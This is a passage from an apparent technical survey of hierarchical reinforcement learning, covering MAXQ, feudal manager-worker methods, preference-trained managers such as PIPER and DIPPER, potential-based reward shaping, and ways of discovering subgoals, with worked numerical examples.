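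Much of MAXQ's gain over flat Q-learning comes from leaving irrelevant information out of each subtask's state, which is a different remedy from either long decisions or early rewards. In the taxi task, a flat Q-learner stores 3,000 values, one for each action in each state. MAXQ stores 14,000 in its plain form, and needs fewer than the flat learner only when each subtask uses just the relevant parts of the state. Navigate doesn't need the passenger's destination or whether the passenger is on board as inputs. With only the taxi's square and the target, its four moves need $25 \times 4 \times 4 = 400$ values instead of 8,000. Get and Put can also share these values, so whatever the taxi learns on the way to a passenger helps with the delivery. In Dietterich's experiments on three tasks, MAXQ-Q with this kind of abstraction learned much faster than flat Q-learning. Without the abstraction,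 MAXQ-Q did no better, and sometimes worse, than HAMQ, an earlier hierarchical algorithm by Parr and Russell in which the programmer writes a partial policy for each subtask. The taxi task isn't a pure case of sparse reward, however, because the taxi also receives a penalty at every step.

### When good parts make a poor whole

Any hierarchy rules out some policies, and MAXQ may not find the best of those that remain. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns a higher total reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy, which need not be hierarchically optimal.

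He illustrates the gap with a robot that starts in a left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of −1 per move. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A subtask called Exit ends at either door with a pseudo-reward of 0, and a subtask called GotoGoal covers the rest. If the robot starts 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, the best policy for Exit takes the lower door, and the whole trip takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves. Taking the upper door makes Exit 2 moves longer but shortens the trip to $4 + 2 = 6$. GotoGoal takes the shortest path from either door, so the trip through the lower door is 2 moves longer than necessary even though both subtasks are solved optimally.

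Pseudo-rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would correct this, because Exit would then compare −6 with −8. But these numbers are the doorways' values, which the agent was supposed to learn. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that a designer can start with guesses, solve the hierarchy, correct the guesses and repeat. This process reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the task without subtasks.

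MAXQ allows this loss because a subtask that ignores what comes next can be reused in any context. Get and Put can share Navigate only because the route to a landmark doesn't depend on the reason for going there. The problem also doesn't arise for Navigate, because it always ends at a single square.

A carelessly defined subtask can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, not just add a few steps. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left-hand room, where Exit sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make.

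Once an agent has learned a hierarchy, it can reconsider its choice of subtask at every step instead of running each subtask to its end. Dietterich found this worthwhile on many problems, although the agent then has to learn values in every state at every level. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that the change doesn't help every algorithm, particularly while the upper policy is still far from its optimum.

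### Managers that set goals

Options and MAXQ subtasks come from a handwritten list. Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning, from the early 1990s, replaces the list with a space of possible subgoals. An upper policy, the manager, picks a subgoal, and a lower policy, the worker, receives it as an extra input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) gives the simplest form of the worker's reward as 1 if the state equals the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The worker gets this reward even when the subgoal is useless for the task, so it can learn to move around before either policy has found the final goal. According to Dietterich, the original algorithm suits only one particular kind of problem and doesn't converge to any well-defined optimum.

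Later versions use neural networks and differ mostly in how they define a subgoal. In FeUdal Networks (2017), a subgoal is a direction in a learned feature space, and the worker receives more reward the more closely the state's movement over the next several steps matches that direction. In HIRO (2018), it is a desired change in the state, such as a displacement of the robot. The manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, and the worker receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the target. Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC (2019), allows more than two levels. Each level below the top has a limited number of actions to reach its subgoal and receives a reward of -1 for each action until it does.

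Robot studies commonly use a two-level form with the following division of labour, where $k$ is a fixed number of steps.

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Input | current state and final goal $g^*$ | current state and subgoal $g_t$ |
| Decides | every $k$ steps | every step |
| Output | a subgoal | a basic action |
| Reward | sum of the task's rewards over the $k$ steps | 0 within a small distance of the subgoal, −1 otherwise |

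Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri (2024), in *LGR2*, write out how both levels learn. Each has its own value network, and training reduces the average square of its error. With the rewards from the table, and $a_{t+1}$ and $g_{t+k}$ for the next choices of the two policies, the errors are

$$\delta_{\text{worker}} = r^{L}_t + \gamma\, Q_L(s_{t+1}, g_t, a_{t+1}) - Q_L(s_t, g_t, a_t),$$

$$\delta_{\text{manager}} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r_{t+i} + \gamma^k\, Q_H(s_{t+k}, g^*, g_{t+k}) - Q_H(s_t, g^*, g_t).$$

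The manager's error has the same form as the option update, with a subgoal replacing the option and a fixed length $k$ replacing $N$. Strictly, the rewards inside the sum should also be discounted. In one of the robot mazes described below, an episode lasts up to 225 steps and the manager sets a subgoal every 15 steps, so neither level has to spread credit over more than 15 decisions. But the manager's reward is as sparse as before, because it gets none until the robot reaches the final goal.

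### Stale data and unreachable subgoals

From the manager's side, the worker is part of the environment, like friction or a slippery floor. Unlike a floor, the worker changes all through training. If $\pi_L^{(m)}$ is the worker's policy after $m$ updates, the place where the robot ends up after $k$ steps has the distribution

$$p^{(m)}(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, g_t) = \Pr\big(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, g_t, \pi_L^{(m)}\big),$$

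and the manager's reward over those steps depends on $m$ as well. The term for such a moving target is non-stationarity.

Most of these algorithms save experience in a replay buffer and reuse it for many updates, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the manager's buffer holds 900 old attempts to get through a doorway, of which 10 per cent succeeded, and 100 recent attempts, of which 90 per cent succeeded. The average success rate in the buffer is 18 per cent, so a manager that relies on it will avoid a doorway that the worker can now get through 90 per cent of the time.

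*S3* (2026) points out that the worker's task also keeps shifting, because the manager changes the subgoals it sets. In a full option hierarchy, more parts change during learning. Klissarov and colleagues list the options' policies, their rewards, their start and stop rules, and the upper policy, each of which depends on the others. One remedy is to learn the parts in turn, for example by letting the upper policy choose options at random until the options are good. Klissarov and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning has always involved some non-stationarity, since even a flat agent's value network has to follow a changing policy.

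Despite this, MAXQ-Q has been proven to converge. In the proof, the value estimates for basic actions converge first. The subtasks directly above them then become fixed learning problems and converge in turn, and so on up to the root. The agent has to break ties between equally good actions in a fixed order, because two equally good ways of finishing a subtask can leave its caller in different states. The proof applies to value tables in the limit of unlimited experience. It doesn't establish how much experience is needed, and it doesn't cover the neural networks used in HIRO and HAC.

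The other persistent problem is that the manager can set subgoals the worker can't reach. A subgoal might be behind a wall, or it might be reachable by a better-trained worker but not the current one. If the worker is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal, it gets the same reward whatever it does and learns nothing from the attempt. The manager learns little too, because it can't distinguish a bad subgoal from a good one that the worker failed to reach.

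### Rewriting the record

HIRO and HAC both respond by editing the manager's stored experience, but in different ways. If the manager sets a subgoal ten metres ahead and the worker gets only six, HAC stores the attempt as if the manager had set the subgoal at six metres. A perfect worker given that subgoal would have ended up in the same place, so the record stays valid as the worker improves. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes this as pretending that the lower level is already optimal. But every subgoal in the edited records succeeds, so nothing discourages the manager from setting impossible ones. HAC therefore keeps the original subgoal for some attempts and penalises the manager if the worker missed it.

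HIRO keeps the worker's current abilities in view. It takes the actions in the old record and looks for a subgoal that would make today's worker likely to repeat them:

$$\tilde g = \arg\max_{g} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \log \pi_L(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i}, g).$$

The search covers a handful of candidates, including the original subgoal and the displacement the robot actually achieved. (HIRO's subgoals are displacements, so it also adjusts $g$ as the robot moves.) The edited record then roughly matches what would happen if the manager set $\tilde g$ now.

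Hindsight experience replay, from 2017, addresses sparse rewards directly by replacing the goal of a failed attempt with a state that the agent did reach. If an arm misses its target and stops at another point, the attempt becomes a correct example of how to reach that point. HAC does this at every level, so even a worker that usually misses its subgoals gets examples of success from the start of training.

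*S3* argues that relabelling leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because it makes the worker look stationary to the manager while the real worker keeps changing. It instead predicts where the worker will end up after several steps and steers the manager towards subgoals for which that prediction is fairly certain. This addresses the causes of both faults but requires learning another model, and a manager that prefers predictable subgoals may be slow to try new ones.

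### Training the manager on comparisons

In *PIPER* (2024), Utsav Singh of IIT Kanpur, Suttle and colleagues borrow a remedy from preference-based fine-tuning. They train a reward model on pairs of upper-level trajectories (sequences of states and subgoals), using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for language models. Whenever the algorithm draws an old record from the manager's buffer, it replaces the stored reward with the reward model's score.

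A program rather than a person compares the trajectories. It counts how often each trajectory was at the goal at the end of a $k$-step stretch and prefers the one with the higher count. Most trajectories never reach the goal, so most pairs would tie. PIPER breaks these ties in hindsight by replacing the goal with a state that one of the two trajectories visited. To discourage unreachable subgoals, it also adds to each trajectory's score a small multiple of $V_L(s_t, g_t)$, the worker's estimate of how well it will do on the subgoal.

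The relabelling removes only some of the non-stationarity in the manager's reward buffer, although Singh and colleagues write that it eliminates all of it. Each record contains the state $s_{t+k}$ that an older worker reached, so the second term of the manager's error still goes stale. The added $V_L$ term changes with the worker, and the reward model changes during training. PIPER dampens the changes in the reward model by using a slowly updated copy of it, and training was much less stable without the copy.

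Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Preference Optimization*, dropped the reward model and trained the manager on the comparisons directly, with a form of DPO, while the worker still learned by reinforcement learning. The same group's follow-up, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), calls the method DIPPER. Let superscript 1 mark the preferred trajectory and 2 the other, and let $d_t = V_L(s_t,g_t) - V_L^*(s_t,g_t)$ be the gap between what the present worker and the best possible worker would earn on a subgoal. The gap is zero or negative. DIPPER's loss is

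$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \Big[\beta \log \pi_H(g^1_t \mid s^1_t, g^*) - \beta \log \pi_H(g^2_t \mid s^2_t, g^*) - \lambda\,(d^1_t - d^2_t)\Big]\Big).$$

If the comparisons follow a reward $r$ for progress towards the final goal, the loss is lowest when the difference in $\beta \log \pi_H$ between the two trajectories equals the difference in $r + \lambda d$. The manager therefore favours subgoals that lead to the goal and, because of the last term, that the current worker handles nearly as well as a perfect worker would. The 2024 version prints the worker's value with the opposite sign. By the same algebra, that sign would make the manager less likely to choose reachable subgoals, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own experiments, where removing the term lowered the success rate.

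The formula omits the reference model used in ordinary DPO. Robots have no pretrained policy to serve as the reference, so the reference here is a uniform policy, which cancels out. These studies add preference learning to hierarchies for robots, but they don't show that a hierarchy helps a language model learn from preferences.

DPO also removes the manager's Bellman error, and with it the stale $s_{t+k}$. The labels stay fixed once the program has assigned them, which is what Singh and colleagues mean by stationary. But a fixed label can become outdated. If a good sequence of subgoals lost its comparison because the worker failed early in training, it keeps the losing label even after the worker has learned to reach those subgoals.

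### How the robots did

The DIPPER experiments use four simulated robot-arm tasks that give a reward only near the final goal: steering the gripper through a four-room maze with randomly placed walls, picking up a block and placing it at a target, pushing a block to a target, and opening a microwave in a kitchen. The manager sets a new subgoal every 7 or 15 steps. The program produced about 10,000 comparisons for each task. In every task except the maze, all methods also had one human demonstration to work from.

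PIPER achieved success rates above 50 per cent on hard tasks where most other methods made no real progress. Hierarchical Preference Optimization reports an improvement of up to 35 per cent over competing methods, and DIPPER reports one of up to 40 per cent, but neither study makes clear whether its figure is in percentage points. The results are curves averaged over five training runs. The axes for DIPPER's curves are marked only up to 40 per cent for pick-and-place and 30 per cent for pushing, so the robot probably still failed most of the time on both.

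In the maze, the older methods HAC and RAPS both did better than the two DPO-based methods, and RAPS also beat PIPER. The manager in RAPS chooses from hand-written movements. Singh and colleagues suggest that the one used in the maze, a straight line to the subgoal, leaves the manager little to learn. On the other tasks HAC and RAPS fell behind, and a flat agent with the same sparse reward made no progress. A flat agent with a hand-designed dense reward did better, beating PIPER on the easier tasks, but it lost to PIPER on the harder ones and failed completely in the kitchen.

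DIPPER outperformed PIPER on every task, but Singh and colleagues had switched off PIPER's hindsight relabelling for the test. In PIPER's own experiments, this component considerably sped up learning in pick-and-place and pushing. It therefore remains unclear whether DPO or a learned reward model works better for a manager.

The evidence given that DIPPER cures both faults is the consistently small distance between the subgoals and the points that the worker reached. This supports the claim that the subgoals are reachable, but a manager could also keep the distance small by choosing trivial subgoals. When $\lambda$ was set too high, the manager did keep choosing trivial subgoals, and the robot never arrived. A small distance is only indirect evidence about non-stationarity, since it doesn't show how much the worker's behaviour changed during training.

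LGR2 keeps the two-level form but uses no comparisons. A language model, which is not itself trained, turns a written instruction into a structured description of the movement, and then into the parameters of a reward function for the manager. The function depends only on the state, the subgoal and the final goal, so it stays the same while the worker changes. The records still contain the states that older workers reached, as in PIPER. Singh and colleagues report success rates above 55 per cent on difficult tasks and transfer to physical robots without further training.

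## Rewarding subgoals without changing the task

In most of the hierarchical methods above, only the lower policy receives the pseudo-reward, and the task's own reward is unchanged. A designer can also add subgoal rewards to the task itself. This works with a flat policy, but the agent may learn to collect the added rewards instead of finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. The agent had to learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, earning rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

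### Rewards that an agent can collect again

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on a 1999 paper of the same name, reduce the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than that, and it can always increase its total by continuing.

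Discounting limits the gain from a repeatable reward but doesn't remove the problem. If the agent can collect a bonus $b$ on every step, collecting it forever is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$. A goal $d$ steps away with reward $B$ is worth $\gamma^{d-1}B$. Zhai and colleagues give an example with $b = 100$, $B = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, in which staying put is worth 1,000 and the agent never leaves. With the same $B$ and $\gamma$, the agent would leave for a goal one step away only if $b$ were below 1, and for a goal ten steps away only if $b$ were below 0.39.

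They advise keeping repeatable rewards small and cite OpenAI's agent for the battle game Dota 2 as an example. Its designers set the reward for winning at 5 and the reward for gaining gold, which happens constantly, at 0.006. Destroying an enemy tower, which can happen only once per tower, earned between 2.25 and 4.5.

### Adding a difference of potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of added reward that is safe whatever its size. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

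$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ignoring discounting, moving to a higher potential earns a bonus and moving back incurs an equal penalty. If Klassen's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns $-1+3$ and a step back earns $-1-3$. A step forward and back therefore totals $-2$, the same as without the potentials.

The general result follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

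$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. The added rewards then change the return of every policy by the same amount. Since the argument works from any starting state, the new values (marked with a prime) are

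$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift is the same for all actions in a state, so the best action stays the same. Advantages don't change either, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the task's rewards except rescaling can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

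The guarantee holds even for a useless potential. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, $\Phi = V^*$. The best action in every state then has a value of zero and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew these numbers would already have solved the task, as with the pseudo-rewards for Dietterich's two doors, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes a grid in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential is $-(4.5-n)\,t/5$, where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is about how many steps a direct trip to the goal takes. For $t = 40$, it starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, so each flag is a rewarded subgoal.

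The basic theorem assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise their added rewards during training as the agent's estimates improve. Researchers do not yet know how fast such a reward can change before it destabilises the learner.

### Repaying the bonuses at the end

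Most tasks in this field end, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can mislead the agent with an example of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The potential of the preceding state is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the agent compares $1{,}000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$. It prefers the first state, despite its reward of 0, whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

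The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. On its last step, the agent then loses reward equal to the potential it has built up. Suppose a maze has two exits, each subgoal reached raises the potential by 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The short route passes one subgoal. The long route passes three, but its exit has a slightly lower reward.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
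| Task's own reward | 10 | 9 |
| Subgoal bonuses | +1 | +3 |
| Total if the agent keeps the bonuses | 11 | 12 |
| Repayment at the exit | −1 | −3 |
| Total after repayment | 10 | 9 |

If the agent keeps the bonuses, it learns to take the wrong exit. Subtracting them at the end of the episode reduces the reward for the last step of the long route to $9 - 3 = 6$ and restores the original ranking of the routes. An agent that reaches two subgoals and then runs out of time loses 2 at the end, so its total is 0.

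The added rewards also sum to zero with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, if the agent reaches the three subgoals on its first three steps and the exit on the fourth, the added rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −3. Their discounted sum is $0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 - 2.187 = 0$. On each step between subgoals, the agent loses 0.1 for every subgoal it has already reached.

Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the added reward on the final step, but the total added reward would still depend on where the episode ends, through the potential of the second-to-last state instead. The final state's potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

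Some methods give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy.

Wang, Poloczek and Jiang (2019), in *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design*, use a separate potential for each subgoal in a sequence. They add a counter of completed subgoals to the state, and when it goes up, the next potential takes over. The shaping terms cancel between switches, but a switch can leave the agent with a net bonus. The counter never goes down, so the agent can collect each bonus only once, but the best policy under the combined rewards may still not be the best one for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each set of subgoals by how much of the task's own reward the trained agent earns.

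### Where the benefit comes from

If the bonuses add up to nothing, it is odd that they help at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found the explanation by comparing two Q-learners. The first starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the added rewards. The second gets no added rewards but starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. After the same experience, the first learner's error is

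$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and the second learner's is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

These are the same number, so both learners make the same updates, and their estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual action-selection rules.

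A potential therefore helps only by giving the learner a head start, which the designer could give a table-based learner by writing $\Phi$ into the table. Wiewiora suggests doing this, though he notes that added rewards may still be useful when the states are continuous. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning, because it is equivalent to bad initial estimates. Koenig and Simmons had shown how much initial estimates matter before an agent finds its first reward.

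In the ten-junction maze, let the potential be 1 from the halfway position onward and 0 elsewhere. This is the same as starting all estimates beyond halfway at 1. Take a Q-learner that replaces its old estimate completely at each update and always picks the corridor with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. It needs 1,364 attempts on average to learn the first half. Beyond halfway, every failed attempt lowers at least one estimate from 1 to 0, and the agent turns to corridors it hasn't ruled out. There are 1,364 such estimates, so the agent finds the exit in fewer than 2,800 attempts on average. Without the potential, learning the route took about 1.4 million attempts.

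A policy-gradient agent gets much less from the same potential. If it credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow, the new return is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential is only a baseline. An attempt that reaches the halfway position and then fails gains 1 and later loses 1, so its first five choices get a return of zero, as they would in any other failed attempt. The agent therefore learns nothing about the first half from having reached the halfway position. To reinforce those choices before the first success, it would have to keep the bonus or use a value network that starts with suitable forecasts.

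The potential can still reduce noise. In the earlier task where only the first of $T$ decisions matters, a potential of 1 after a correct first choice moves the reward from the end to that choice, so the noise no longer grows with the horizon.

### Subgoals that can be reached only once

Instead of deducting the subgoal reward later, designers often rely on subgoals that an agent can't reach twice. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learners on a small Pacman game with one ghost that always takes the shortest path to the player. Eating all the food wins the game and gives a reward of 10, and getting caught gives a reward of -10. They varied the reward for each food pellet and for each step survived, and measured the share of 1,000 test games that the agents won.

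| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Food rewards helped a lot early on, but by 2,500 episodes the agents without them had almost caught up. The reward for surviving did lasting harm. Agents that received it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and usually got caught in the end.

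Zhai and colleagues call a subgoal one-way if no sequence of actions leads from it back to itself. Eating a pellet is one-way because the state includes which pellets remain, and an eaten pellet never returns. Reaching a square in an ordinary maze is not one-way, since the agent can step off the square and back on. In their maze experiments, they made the marked squares one-way by removing each marker after the first visit.

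This condition prevents loops, but an agent can still take a detour to collect more bonuses. Suppose the goal is 5 steps away. A one-way subgoal is 2 steps away, and the goal is another 5 steps from there. With a goal reward of $B$ and a subgoal reward of $B_I$, the agent goes straight to the goal only if

$$\gamma^4 B > \gamma B_I + \gamma^6 B.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this requires a goal reward more than 7.2 times the subgoal reward.

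The same calculation helps explain why agents in the grid with keys and doors settled on a 24-step path although a 12-step path existed. Arriving after 12 steps instead of 24 is worth $0.9^{11} - 0.9^{23} = 0.225$ of the goal reward. When the goal reward is 10, that is 2.25 points, while agents on the longer path can collect about 8 more points from keys and doors, before discounting. When the goal reward is 1,000, the shorter path is worth an extra 225 points.

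With the larger goal reward, the agents learned the short path, but slowly. After 150 episodes, all 100 agents reached the goal, in 22.5 steps on average. The average was still 19.4 steps after 750 episodes and fell to 13 only after 1,550. The agents had quickly learned a working path from the subgoal rewards, but it included a detour that took most of their training to unlearn.

If the subgoal bonuses came from a potential, and the agent lost the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode, the short path would stay optimal for any goal reward. Zhai and colleagues object that suitable potentials are hard to find in practice and that designers usually have to approximate them with neural networks. The objection is fair for the ideal potential, but a count of the keys collected and doors opened so far would also be a valid potential and needs no network.

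### Equal rewards and rising rewards

Even when two reward functions lead to the same best policy, one may be much easier to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested this by counting how often a Q-learner preferred the correct action on a chain of 60 states, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The agent can step left or right, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

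Their goal-only design gives a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The first design with subgoals makes every third state a subgoal, 19 in all, and changes the reward there to −0.7. The agent learned more slowly with these equal subgoal rewards than with the goal-only design. In a third design, the subgoal rewards rise towards the goal, and the agent learned much faster than with equal subgoal rewards.

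The likely reason is that the agent can return to these subgoals. Stepping back and forth over one gives an average reward of −0.85 per move, compared with −0.9 for walking on. Reaching the goal makes walking on only slightly better overall. From the first subgoal, walking to the goal has a discounted return of about −17.0, and stepping back and forth forever has one of about −17.1, so a learner with slightly wrong estimates can easily misjudge which is better. Staying is less attractive if the next subgoal has a higher reward than the current one.

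Sowerby and colleagues also tried giving every state its own reward. Under one such design, the best action had almost the same value as the next best, and the agent learned much more slowly than under a well-designed one. Frequent feedback therefore doesn't guarantee fast learning. But their method for finding good rewards takes the correct policy as an input, so it can't design rewards for a task nobody has solved.

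### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known early success with subgoal rewards avoids changing the task in another way, by keeping those rewards separate from the task's own. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced h-DQN, a two-level version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. As with the managers and workers above, the upper policy learns from the task's reward and the lower policy from a pseudo-reward for reaching its goal. The lower policy keeps the same goal until it succeeds or the episode ends.

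They first tried the idea, without neural networks, on a chain of six states. The agent starts next to the left end, where the episode stops. It earns 1 if it has visited the right end first and 0.01 otherwise. A step to the right fails half the time. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning only 0.01. The two-level agent, for which any state could be a goal, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches the right end only one time in five.

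The harder test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key, which earns 100 points, and then open a door for another 300. A flat DQN scored 0, and the best earlier system averaged 4.16. Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector and had the upper policy choose goals from the detected objects, such as the ladders, the doors and the key. They trained the lower policy on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both levels together for another 2 million. The lower policy learned to reach the nearer objects first and the key later, and the agent eventually earned around 400 points per episode.

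This was strong evidence that subgoals can help an agent learn from a sparse reward when a flat learner fails. However, h-DQN combines decisions that last many steps, pseudo-rewards and separate policies, and the experiment did not include a flat agent that received bonuses for reaching the same objects. The detector also gave h-DQN information that the earlier systems lacked. Kulkarni and colleagues say an agent would still need other abilities to solve the whole game, including automatic object discovery, short-term memory and the ability to abandon a goal partway.

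## Where the subgoals come from

Decomposition moves much of the difficulty from finding the reward to finding the subgoals. Subgoals shorten the search only if someone or something supplies the knowledge needed to choose them before the agent has found the reward. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge could aim for the key because its designers had built it an object detector. In the ten-junction maze, only one of the 1,024 halfway positions lies on the way out, so whoever places a reward at that position must already know half the route.

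### Designers

People who understood the task wrote most of the subgoals so far, such as Dietterich's subtasks for the taxi. This often takes the least work, but every new task needs new subgoals, and people can't write them for a task that no one knows how to break up.

Xing (2019), in *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried subgoals general enough to fit any Atari game. The manager sets three at once: change the pixels in one block of the screen, move in a given direction, and change one of the features the network has learned to detect. The worker earns a reward for each subgoal it satisfies, on top of the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent reached the same top score as earlier hierarchical agents with less training, and it learned more slowly with only one or two of the subgoals. In Alien and Frostbite,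 where rewards are more frequent, it scored far below Ape-X, a non-hierarchical agent. General subgoals save the designer work but don't indicate which changes on the screen matter.

### The shape of the state space

A bottleneck, such as the doorway between two rooms, is a useful subgoal no matter where in the second room the goal is, and a program can search for it. Suppose a doorway joins two rooms of three squares each. The agent can step from any square to the other two in that room or to the doorway, and from the doorway to any of the six squares.

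The survey by Klissarov and colleagues describes several ways to find the doorway. McGovern and Barto's method, from 2001, looks for states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones. If $p_\tau(s)$ is the share of attempt $\tau$ that the agent spent in state $s$, the score, called diverse density, is

$$DD(s) = \prod_{\tau \,\in\, \text{successes}} p_\tau(s) \prod_{\tau \,\in\, \text{failures}} \big(1 - p_\tau(s)\big).$$

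Suppose the agent starts on square A in the left room and has to reach square F in the right one. It succeeds twice, by the routes A–door–F and A–B–door–F, and fails five times by visiting A, B and C without leaving the room. The doorway scores $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = 0.083$. Square A was also part of both successes, but the failures reduce its score to $0.083 \times (2/3)^5 = 0.011$. The goal scores the same as the doorway but is no use as a subgoal. The method's weakness is that the agent needs successes before it can compute any scores, and when rewards are sparse, the first success is the hardest to get.

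Betweenness depends on the map instead, and measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. In the example, every shortest path from a square on the left to one on the right goes through the doorway, so the doorway scores $3 \times 3 = 9$ and every other square scores 0. Şimşek and Barto's 2008 method weights each pair of states by the reward the agent expects on the way from one to the other, so it too requires the agent to have solved the task several times. Its subgoals therefore come too late to help with the first search, though they can still speed up the spread of values and help with later tasks.

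An earlier method of theirs, relative novelty, works while the agent is still exploring. It gives each state a novelty of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far, and divides the average novelty just after a state by the average just before it. If the agent has visited each square on the left 100 times and each square on the right 4 times, novelty jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 when the agent goes through the doorway from left to right, a ratio of 5. Within either room the ratio is about 1.

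Spectral methods use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes which states are neighbours. In its simplest form this matrix, the graph Laplacian, is $L = D - A$. $A$ has a 1 for each pair of neighbours, and $D$ has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. Apart from the constant vector, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue changes as little as possible between neighbours, so it tends to separate regions that have few connections. In the example it is

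$$e = (\underbrace{1,1,1}_{\text{left room}},\ \underbrace{0}_{\text{door}},\ \underbrace{-1,-1,-1}_{\text{right room}}).$$

For a square on the left, the matrix gives $3 \times 1 - (1 + 1 + 0) = 1$, and for the doorway it gives $6 \times 0 - (3 - 3) = 0$. So $Le = e$, and the eigenvalue is 1.

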